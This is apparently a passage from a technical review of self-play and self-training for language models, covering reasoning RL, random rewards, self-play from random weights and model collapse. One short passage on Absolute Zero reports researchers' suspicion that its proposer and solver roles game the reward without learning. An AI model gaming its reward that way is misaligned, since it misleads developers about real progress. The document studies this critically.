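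Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same result appeared in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. Making the trained models' answers more random did not eliminate the difference between them and the original model. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable.

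Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its original version, however many attempts each was allowed. This shows that the student gained something from outside, but it doesn't show how the teacher acquired it. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger model.

A high pass@256 is also of limited practical use, because somebody still has to find the correct answer among 256 attempts. And on long tasks, making existing abilities more reliable can amount to adding a new ability. Suppose a problem has twenty independent steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 60% to 90%. The chance of solving the whole problem rises from about 1 in 27,000 to 12%. In 128 attempts, the original model would have less than a 1% chance of solving it, while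 the trained model would almost certainly succeed. Training would therefore raise pass@128 on this problem, even though the original model could already do every step.

Yue and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with a single written answer. They expect that longer training, better exploration or many-step interaction with an environment could change the result. AlphaProof supports this, because its trained network reached a success rate on Olympiad problems that earlier versions could not match even with far more searching. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues for the opposite conclusion when training follows a curriculum. The 2025 results are good evidence about the training runs they cover but do not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning.

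### Measuring what self-play produces

Wei Liu and colleagues tested whether self-play produces more learnable information over time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Absolute Zero's public code for nine rounds and estimated the epiplexity of each round's problems. The table gives the solver's average reward, which can be negative, and the learnable information in thousands of bits:

| Round | Induction: reward | Induction: information | Abduction: reward | Abduction: information | Deduction: reward | Deduction: information |
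|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 76 | 0.15 | 49 | −0.04 | 146 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 459 | 0.73 | 49 | 0.24 | 149 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 77 | 0.85 | 50 | 0.27 | 45 |
| 7 | −0.19 | 462 | 0.88 | 181 | 0.33 | 152 |
| 9 | −0.15 | 474 | 0.94 | 49 | 0.32 | 160 |

The solver's reward rose in all three types of task, but the learnable information fluctuated. In abduction, the proposer's reward fell from −0.15 to −0.46 as the solver's rose. The researchers suspect that when reward moves between roles like this without a matching change in learnable information, the proposer and solver are gaming the reward rather than learning. They conclude that rising reward is not a reliable sign of progress.

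The figures are weaker evidence that the problems themselves got better and worse. For induction, every estimate across the nine rounds is close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits. The method may have caused these jumps. For each round, the researchers trained a model on the problems for several passes and took the estimate from the pass that gave the shortest total description of the data. Later passes give higher estimates, so a small change in the data could change which pass is chosen and make the estimate jump. The experiment also followed only one small model, and the researchers acknowledge that epiplexity has not been widely validated. Absolute Zero did improve a similar 3B coding model, so a loop can evidently teach a model something even if epiplexity does not rise steadily.

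Wei Liu and colleagues propose three remedies:

1. **Pass the solver's progress back to the other roles.** A better solver should help train the proposer and the verifier. For instance, it could write a good solution first and then a problem to match.
2. **Increase the model's capacity as training continues.** Developers could add parameters or allow longer reasoning, so that the model can learn from more complex problems.
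3. **Look for outside information.** The proposer should use the solver's failures to decide which documents to search for, then turn them into new problems.

They did not build a system that combines all three remedies. J-Zero offers some support for the first, because its solver kept improving for longer when its judge was also trained. However, one suggested way to train the verifier rewards reasoning that makes a known correct answer more probable, which again requires an answer key.

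The evidence that greater capacity helps is mixed. In a separate experiment, Wei Liu and colleagues trained solvers of different sizes on the same synthetic problems. Learnable information rose with the solver's size and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data. Song and colleagues found that large and small models stopped improving after about the same number of rounds, which also suggests that size alone is not enough. Wei Liu and colleagues recommend increasing capacity only together with new kinds of problems.

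### More variety or more information?

Some loops may stop improving before they have used up what the model already knows. *R-Diverse* tests this by reducing repetition in an R-Zero-style loop. It keeps a permanent memory of earlier questions and penalises the challenger for returning to them. It also compares questions by the reasoning skills they require instead of their wording. Across ten benchmarks, the model kept improving for more rounds than with earlier methods. The memory contains only questions the system wrote itself, so at least part of the earlier plateau came from repetition rather than a lack of outside information.

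SPICE, a 2025 system, adds outside information. Its challenger reads a document from a large collection and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. The solver must answer without seeing the document. This gives the two roles different knowledge even though they start from the same model, and it replaces the majority vote with an answer from a source. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the challenger's reward for a valid question as

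r = exp( −(v − 0.25)² / 0.02 )

where v is the variance of the solver's results, q(1 − q) for a pass rate q. The reward is 1 when half the answers are correct, 0.82 when a quarter are, and 0.28 when a tenth are.

Yu and colleagues also built their own system, R-Few, which shows the challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and trains the solver on some of them. The examples come from 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000, or about 2,300 or 11,600 questions. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

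| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |

SPICE and R-Few both beat the systems that use no outside text. But R-Zero achieved about two-thirds of SPICE's improvement with either model, so most of the gain did not require documents. The comparison is approximate because the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero come from SPICE's developers, while Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves.

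With the 8B model, SPICE beat R-Zero by 3.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.9 on SuperGPQA, two tests that cover many academic subjects, but scored about a point lower on MATH-500 and on Olympiad problems. This would make sense if SPICE's documents mainly added knowledge. However, SPICE also led by 7.2 points on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, so knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

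Documents also make questions more varied and their answer labels more reliable, and a comparison with R-Zero cannot separate these effects from the effect of new knowledge. SPADE's results suggest that variety matters a great deal. Removing its memory of past environments lowered scores about as much as removing the documents did, even though the memory held only environments that the model had written. SPADE's developers call both the documents and the memory critical, and they argue that self-play without outside text cannot pose challenges beyond the model's own knowledge.

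None of these systems fully tests the third remedy. Wei Liu and colleagues want the model to work out what it does not know and search for it, which they consider a major unsolved problem, whereas SPICE draws on a fixed collection of documents and R-Few on a fixed set of examples. In Song and colleagues' experiment, models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to factual questions, so a model may be poor at judging which facts it should look up.

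## How much human data is left in "zero data" systems?

SPICE and R-Few use human documents and questions, whereas Absolute Zero and R-Zero describe their systems as learning from "zero data". But those systems still start from a model pretrained on a very large body of human text. "Zero data" usually means only that people wrote no new tasks or answers for the later training.

The table below compares six systems on the four human inputs, with the verifier representing judgements of quality. It also lists who wrote the prompts (instructions to the model) and what ended training. Only the system in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used no human text, because both of its models started from random numbers.

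| System | Text | Tasks | Answers | Verifier | Prompts | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained model | One trivial program | None | Python, with checks that researchers wrote | Researchers | Preset number of rounds |
| R-Zero | Pretrained model | None | None | Majority vote | Researchers | Three rounds |
| J-Zero | Pretrained model | None | None | Existing reward model, trained further | Researchers | Ten rounds |
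| SPADE | Pretrained model and 15,000 documents | None | None | Programs that the model wrote | Researchers | 400 rounds, then the version with the best benchmark average |
| R-Few | Pretrained model | 2,300 or 11,600 questions | Answers to those questions | Majority vote and human answers | Researchers | 100 solver steps |
| Self-Play Pretraining | None | None | None | A formula for learning progress | None needed | Chosen afterwards by error on natural data |

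Even a prompt relies on human knowledge. Yu and colleagues prompt R-Few's challenger to write a problem, from any high-school or university subject, that fewer than 30% of college students could solve. The model can follow this instruction only because it was trained on text about universities, their subjects and what students find hard.

Answer keys can also be reintroduced at the end. SPADE's developers, for example, used benchmark scores to choose which saved version of the model to report.

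### What the pretrained model brings

Self-play helps some base models much more than others, which suggests that the human text they were trained on still matters. With Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues found gains in mathematics ranging from 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 15.2 for the coding version of Qwen2.5 7B. The coding model started 3.6 points behind the general Qwen2.5 model and finished 0.7 ahead, probably because its extra training on code helped it learn from problems about programs.

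Llama also gained little from human-curated problems, so the quality of the self-written ones doesn't seem to explain the difference.

### Gains from random rewards

A more extreme test removes all useful information from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 300 steps with GRPO and varied the rule for the reward:

| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
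|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, they picked problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong and rewarded solutions that gave that wrong answer. In the pencil problem, they would reward the answer 5.

These gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, usually improved little or got worse with the uninformative rewards, although OLMo 2 learned well from correct ones. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL, the majority-vote method, on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others. Much of the evidence for self-training comes from Qwen models, so it may apply less to other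 models than it appears to.

On average, a random reward should not change a model at all. Every solution has the same 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contains, so the expected advantage of any solution y is

E[A(y)] = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

and the expected update is zero too. Researchers have proposed several reasons why Qwen improves anyway.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that stops GRPO from changing a token's probability too far in one batch. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but it can reach the lower limit of 72%. Clipping therefore cuts off some of the downward pushes on this token and none of the upward ones. A token at 10% can reach both limits, 12% and 8%. As a result, random pushes tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to produce.

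One such preference in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its solutions before training and in over 90% afterwards. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions without it.

This habit can explain only part of the gain. If both types of solution had stayed as accurate as before, a rise from 65% to 90% would have increased the overall score by about 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%, but the model gained 21 points. The habit is also not always necessary for a gain. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama also benefited from uninformative rewards on two types of task, where it almost never wrote code.

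The role of clipping is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training with random rewards as mainly changing how spread out the model's choices are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a calculation that the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal.

Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. The review reports that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore make a model more likely to retrieve stored answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this account. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the rewards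 that did not use true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, a fixed layout for requests and replies, substantially reduced the base models' accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from a better prompt alone.

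Memorised tests and clipping do not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They compared two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B. The earlier one came from the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one had been trained on 5 billion more tokens, an increase of about 0.13%, from a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused data.

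Both versions trained on exactly the same solutions with exactly the same random rewards:

| Who wrote the solutions | Who trained on them | Score before | Average gain, in points | Best final score in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
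| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The data and rewards were identical within each pair, so the difference must come from what the models had learned earlier. A model's ability before this training only partly predicts how much it can improve. Mao and colleagues rewarded two OLMo 2 versions for correct answers. Both had scored 3.5% beforehand, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

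The best runs make random rewards look better than they are. In the row with the 80% result, the average final score was only 18%. A developer needs a test with an answer key to find the lucky run, but the random reward was supposed to make an answer key unnecessary.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A short human instruction was therefore enough to elicit behaviour that the model had learned from its earlier data and that training could then strengthen.

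### What a few thousand human questions add

R-Few takes its human questions from WebInstruct, a collection mined from the web. R-Few beat R-Zero by 1.4 to 3 points on average, depending on the model and the number of questions.

Yu and colleagues also compared R-Few, which used 5% of the questions, to General-Reasoner, which used all of them. The 8B version of R-Few scored 0.7 points higher than General-Reasoner, but the 4B version scored 3.6 points lower.

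The human questions seem to help partly by keeping the challenger from drifting. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps, then rose again only because the questions had become extremely long. R-Few's questions became harder while their length and variety stayed steady. Choosing the examples also gives developers some control over what the model improves at. Questions from one subject mostly improved results in that subject, although mathematics questions helped more widely.

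It is harder to say how much of R-Few's lead comes from the human questions. R-Few also trains the solver only on questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time. The table gives the 8B model's averages with and without this selection:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 67.6 | 36.3 |
| R-Few without selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human questions | 71.0 | 38.9 |

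More than half of R-Few's lead in mathematics disappears without the selection. R-Few's challenger also gets brief training on the required format, and no experiment removes only the human questions. Two of the nine benchmarks, AMC and GPQA-Diamond, account for more than half of the overall lead over R-Zero. The results suggest that a few thousand human questions are useful, but they do not reliably measure how much each one contributes.

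### Starting from random weights

Experiments with pretrained models cannot show what self-play would achieve without human text. Cowsik and colleagues tested self-play without it, using two small models that shared an architecture and started from random parameters. The *generator* wrote computer programs, and the *learner* tried to predict their outputs.

The programs use a minimal language with eight instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, repeat a loop, and read or write a byte (a number from 0 to 255). For example, `+[.++]` adds one to a cell, then repeatedly writes out the cell's number and adds two, so it outputs 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. With unlimited time and memory, the language could express any computation. Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops after a fixed number of steps. The generator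 can therefore produce usable data from the start, when it writes almost at random.

Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds programs from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of successful ones.
2. The machine runs each program. A program can read random bytes, so it may produce a different output each time.
3. The learner takes one training step on the outputs, predicting each byte from those before it.
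4. The generator receives a reward for each program, and training makes programs with high rewards more likely.

Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict would fail, because the generator could fill the output with random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that continue what the learner has recently been learning:

r = | Σ_j g_j · p_j · Δ_j |

The sum runs over the learner's parameters. For parameter j, the gradient g_j measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the learner's error on this program's output. Δ_j is the difference between the parameter's value halfway through the training so far and its value now, and p_j is a scaling factor from the training algorithm.

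Suppose the learner has two parameters, both scaling factors are 1, and only the first parameter has changed, so that Δ is (3, 0). A program with the gradient (2, 0) scores 6 because training on it would further change the parameter that has been moving, while a program with the gradient (0, 2) scores 0. Random bytes should score low because their gradients don't add up to a consistent direction. An output that the learner already predicts perfectly also scores low because its gradient is close to zero.

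The main comparison is with a fixed sampler, which draws instructions at random and never adapts to the learner. Both methods can produce the same programs, so the comparison isolates the benefit of choosing programs to suit the learner. The researchers then tested the learners on natural data without training them on any. The scores below are in bits per byte, for learners with 1 million parameters. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values scores 8.

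| Data | Self-play | Self-play with shuffled rewards | Fixed sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| Small colour images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

On web text, 5.34 bits means the learner typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for guessing. That is real progress for a model trained without any words, but far from enough to write a sentence.

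The shuffled version gives each program the reward that another program earned. It still achieved about three-quarters of self-play's improvement over the fixed sampler on text and about 70% on DNA, so much of the benefit in those two domains did not depend on rewarding the right programs. Reusing and altering old programs may account for some of it. Accurate rewards mattered more for images, where the shuffled version achieved only 37% of the improvement.

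Self-play's score of 2.29 bits per symbol on the DNA file could come mostly from learning that letters keep the same case for long stretches, with little learned about the bases themselves. The file uses eight symbols because each of the four bases can appear in upper or lower case, and lower case commonly marks repetitive stretches. Guessing evenly among the eight symbols takes 3 bits per symbol, which is about what the fixed sampler's learner scored. Predicting the case perfectly and guessing evenly among the four bases would take 2 bits.

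Cowsik and colleagues next asked how quickly the error falls as computing power increases. They trained models of several sizes, took the best result at each level of computing, C, and fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the error that remains however much computing the method gets, and α measures how quickly the rest disappears. The researchers compared their exponents with published ones for models trained directly on the same kind of data:

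| Data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small colour images | 0.066 or 0.145, depending on byte order | 0.065–0.10 |
| Recorded speech | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

Ten times as much computing removes about 25% of the avoidable error on text (exponent 0.123), 28% on images (0.145) and 63% on DNA (0.435). The fixed sampler improved much more slowly.

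Systems with similar exponents can still differ in ability, because self-play can level off at a much higher error. The exponents are also imprecise. The two image results use the same pictures with the colour values in a different order, yet one exponent is more than twice the other.

Other tests suggest the generator finds useful structure. By round 512, it had written programs that output Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million programs from the fixed sampler. New learners also did better on natural data when they trained on programs from longer self-play runs, and the epiplexity of those programs rose steadily. Epiplexity fluctuated, by contrast, in Wei Liu and colleagues' experiment with Absolute Zero.

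The learner could also pick up simple rules from examples in its input, without further training. It learned to reverse strings and look up pairs almost perfectly. When it saw examples of adding two bytes, it first copied earlier numbers, then got the lower half of the sum right after about four examples and the upper half after about eight. Learners trained on the fixed sampler's programs showed little of this ability. A third group, trained on random artificial grammars, which people had designed to resemble language, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

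Natural data and human knowledge still helped to shape the system, although it had no human training data. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by measuring error on web text and DNA, which they never used for training. They chose the reward formula after trying several alternatives on a small scale, and they added ten shortcuts to the language for combinations of instructions that human programmers often use. The fixed sampler had the same shortcuts and the same method for choosing settings, so these choices don't explain why self-play did better.

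A deeper limit is that the learner cannot discover particular facts, such as which school bought the pencils. Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns from data into universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, and contingent information, such as names, dates and the spelling of words. They write the error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information available to it and D_u the amount of universal structure. Here C is a constant, not computing power. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the error due to missing facts stays however long training continues.

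Self-play may therefore be more useful as preparation for ordinary pretraining. A 24.4-million-parameter model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound recordings before it stopped improving, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, it needed 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. These savings don't count the computation used for self-play, and the difference in accuracy had narrowed considerably by the end. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold in a model hundreds or thousands of times larger.

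### What companies disclose about deployed models

Commercial models are harder to audit than research systems. Several leading companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the text came from models, even when a company says it uses synthetic data.

The Allen Institute published OLMo 2's training data and many saved versions of the model, so Mao and colleagues could link the change in how the model responded to random rewards with the start of the curated training stage. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen2.5-Math but not its training text, so researchers checking whether it had seen MATH-500 had to test whether it could complete the problems from memory.

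Information about tasks and judgements is similarly uneven. Google DeepMind gave figures for the expert translations and human proofs behind AlphaProof, but the reports about OpenAI's former investment bankers do not establish how many of their demonstrations a model trains on. Auditing a general assistant like the one in the table would require knowing how much model-written text was in its pretraining data, how many post-training tasks people wrote, and how much expert work went into the answers and grading rules.

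## Does repeated training on model output degrade a model?

A model gets worse if developers repeatedly train it on its own unfiltered output and discard the earlier data. Random sampling error is enough to cause this decline, even when nothing goes wrong in training. The model can hold its quality if developers keep the earlier data, and it can improve if a reliable verifier selects its training data.

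### How sampling error removes variety

The simplest model to follow through this loop is a bell curve. Suppose its variance, a measure of how widely it spreads, starts at 1. Each round draws 100 random numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one. The usual way to fit it, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the 100 numbers are most probable. This slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures how far the numbers lie from their own average, which is closer to them than the true centre is. On average,

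new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

where n is the number of samples. With 100 samples, the curve loses 1% of its variance per round, and after 100 rounds 0.99^100 ≈ 37% is left.

Most runs do worse than this average, because a few runs whose variance happened to grow pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13%. Correcting the estimate for its bias does not help much. The average then stays at 1, but the median still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds and below 0.01% after 1,000. The median falls because gains and losses multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, since nobody can afford to train a long series of language models many times.

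Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 samples per round, the average variance falls by 0.01% each round. If the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every round, the average variance never falls below about 98% of its original value.

Rare events can disappear much sooner. Suppose one word in 1,000 is "abacus" and each new model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The first sample has a 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% chance of missing the word. A model that only counts words would then give "abacus" a probability of zero and never write it, so later models couldn't relearn it. The chance that the word has disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. In the runs where it survives ten rounds, it is on average about six times as common as it was originally. A neural network never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so it loses rare words more gradually.

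### The experiment behind the alarm

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Each generated dataset was as large as the original.

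The experiment measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. In one version, later generations trained on none of the original text. The paper reports the resulting degradation as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. In a second version, each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

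The text itself deteriorated more visibly. The ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original, so repetitive phrases were not the cause of the deterioration.

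Sampling error may not explain all of this. The model chose its continuations by beam search, which keeps the most probable of several candidates and so favours common phrasing from the first round, before any rare words have dropped out by chance. The paper's mathematical argument also covers only full replacement, in which each model trains only on the newest output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a misprint in the notation for this assumption.

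### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data with new model output each round with adding that output to everything collected before. They tested accumulation because existing web pages remain available after a model is trained. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each round they generated a new set of the same size and trained a fresh model. The error on the original stories rose with every round under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. The "real" data was itself synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories.

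The researchers explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let e₁ be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. After n rounds,

replacement: error = e₁ × n

accumulation: error = e₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ e₁ × π²/6

Every round of generated data contains new random noise. If each round's data replaces the previous data, all of that noise affects the next model and adds to the noise from earlier rounds. If the data accumulates instead, round 10 supplies only a tenth of the training set, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as far. Error is measured as squared distance, so round 10 adds a hundredth as much error as it would under replacement. The total over all rounds therefore stays below π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times the error that a single round adds under replacement.

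Accumulation also gives later models more data, but quantity alone does not explain the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried a version that discards the old data and generates a larger synthetic set each round. Its error still grows without limit, though slowly. The table gives the error in the regression model as a multiple of e₁, and adds what would happen if every round brought new real data instead:

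| Rounds | New real data, all kept | Accumulation | Growing synthetic set, old data discarded | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.55 | 2.93 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 5.19 | 100 |

A model can therefore get worse even when its error is bounded. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the model has 100 times as much data as at the start, but its error is 63% higher. With the same amount of real data, its error would have fallen by 99%.

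A model can also lose rare cases while its average performance remains acceptable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. Error also kept rising, though far more slowly than under replacement. The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the only flaw in the generated data is random noise, so it does not cover a model that makes the same mistake every time.

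### How much harm can 1% do?

Systematic mistakes are the subject of Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also analyse regression, but let the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule and hold its share of the training set fixed as the set grows. In a simple case with many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise, p the synthetic share and c² the mismatch between the synthetic and real rules. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below p²c².

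This is the source of the claim that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. "Collapse" here means that additional data eventually stops helping, which is a much milder failure than producing irrelevant text about jackrabbits. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. With a 1% share of synthetic data, the error floor is 0.0001. At 10,000 examples, this adds only 1% to the error from limited data, and the two become equal at a million examples. With a 10% share, they are equal at 10,000 examples. A small share of bad data therefore matters more to a developer with a very large dataset than to one with a small dataset.

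The result is compatible with a bounded error under accumulation, because a bounded error can still stop falling. It also depends on c² staying the same. If a better generator halves the mismatch, the error floor halves too.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 models trained on children's stories. Adding moderate amounts of synthetic stories slowed the models' improvement from additional data. The researchers expect this improvement to plateau eventually but did not observe a plateau. The safe share of synthetic data also seems to vary, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes an upper limit that depends on the task.

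### Eight meanings of collapse

These papers partly disagree because they use one word for different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so this is not a neutral review, but the definitions are useful whichever side is right. The table includes the group's forecast for large models pretrained on web data:

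| What "collapse" means | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Error rises at all | None given |
| Error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | None given |
| Additional data helps less than it used to | May happen |
| Whole types of data vanish or blur together | Will happen to some extent |
| Rare cases vanish | Will happen to some extent |
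| The model produces things unlike any real data | None given |

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In an experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

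The definitions can also conflict within one paper. Shumailov's team proved that the expected distance between the original bell curve and its later copies grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting centre, not the shrinking variance. With 100 samples per round, the centre moves about a tenth of a standard deviation in a random direction from its last position, so after 100 rounds it is typically about one standard deviation from where it started.

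They also find that, in the word-counting example, the expected number of rounds before only one word remains is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original text. With the amount of text on the web, trillions of generations would pass before anyone noticed the start of total collapse. But rare words can disappear much sooner. "Abacus" had a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, and a larger sample only shifts that risk to rarer words.

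The forecasts assume that developers keep their old data, add to it and filter it better over time. That seems reasonable for pretraining, because companies already hold large collections of older human text. It applies less to post-training, where a model often learns only from its newest output.

### A test on larger models

Most of these experiments used very small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, repeated the loop with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued its pretraining on them alone. It started each text either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage in its original training data. The table compares the original models with those after three rounds, using the average of six benchmarks and the perplexity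 on the original training data:

| Model | Tokens supplied | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original model | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| 7B | 0 | 58.6 | 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 58.4 | 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.0 | 12.01 |
| 13B | Original model | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 13B | 0 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

The performance losses are small but consistent, and the 3 billion synthetic tokens are less than 0.1% of the 7B model's earlier training data. Perplexity improved only once, in the first round, when the 13B model trained from scratch went from 9.61 to 9.32 before getting worse.

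Some of the decline could come from further training itself, regardless of the text. To check, the researchers instead trained the original models on a billion tokens from their existing training collections. The 7B model improved. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3 with one collection and fell to 65.1 with the other, compared with 64.5 after one round of training on its own output. Self-generated text was therefore worse training data than curated text, but for the 13B model the gap after one round was less than a point.

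Nakamura and colleagues also tried three ways of filtering the 7B model's text by the model's own perplexity. Unfiltered text gave an average score of 59.5, compared with the original 59.9. Keeping the middle third matched the original score, but none of the filters exceeded it. Lack of variety did not seem to explain the losses, because a measure of how much the generated texts differed from one another was not consistently related to the scores. Low quality seems a likelier cause, since GPT-4o preferred the original training text to the 7B model's unprompted writing in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

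The researchers conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that the gains from successful self-improvement probably come from pipelines into which people have built outside knowledge. The experiment supports the first claim for these models over three rounds, but it doesn't test the second because none of its versions used such a pipeline.

### One data point from outside

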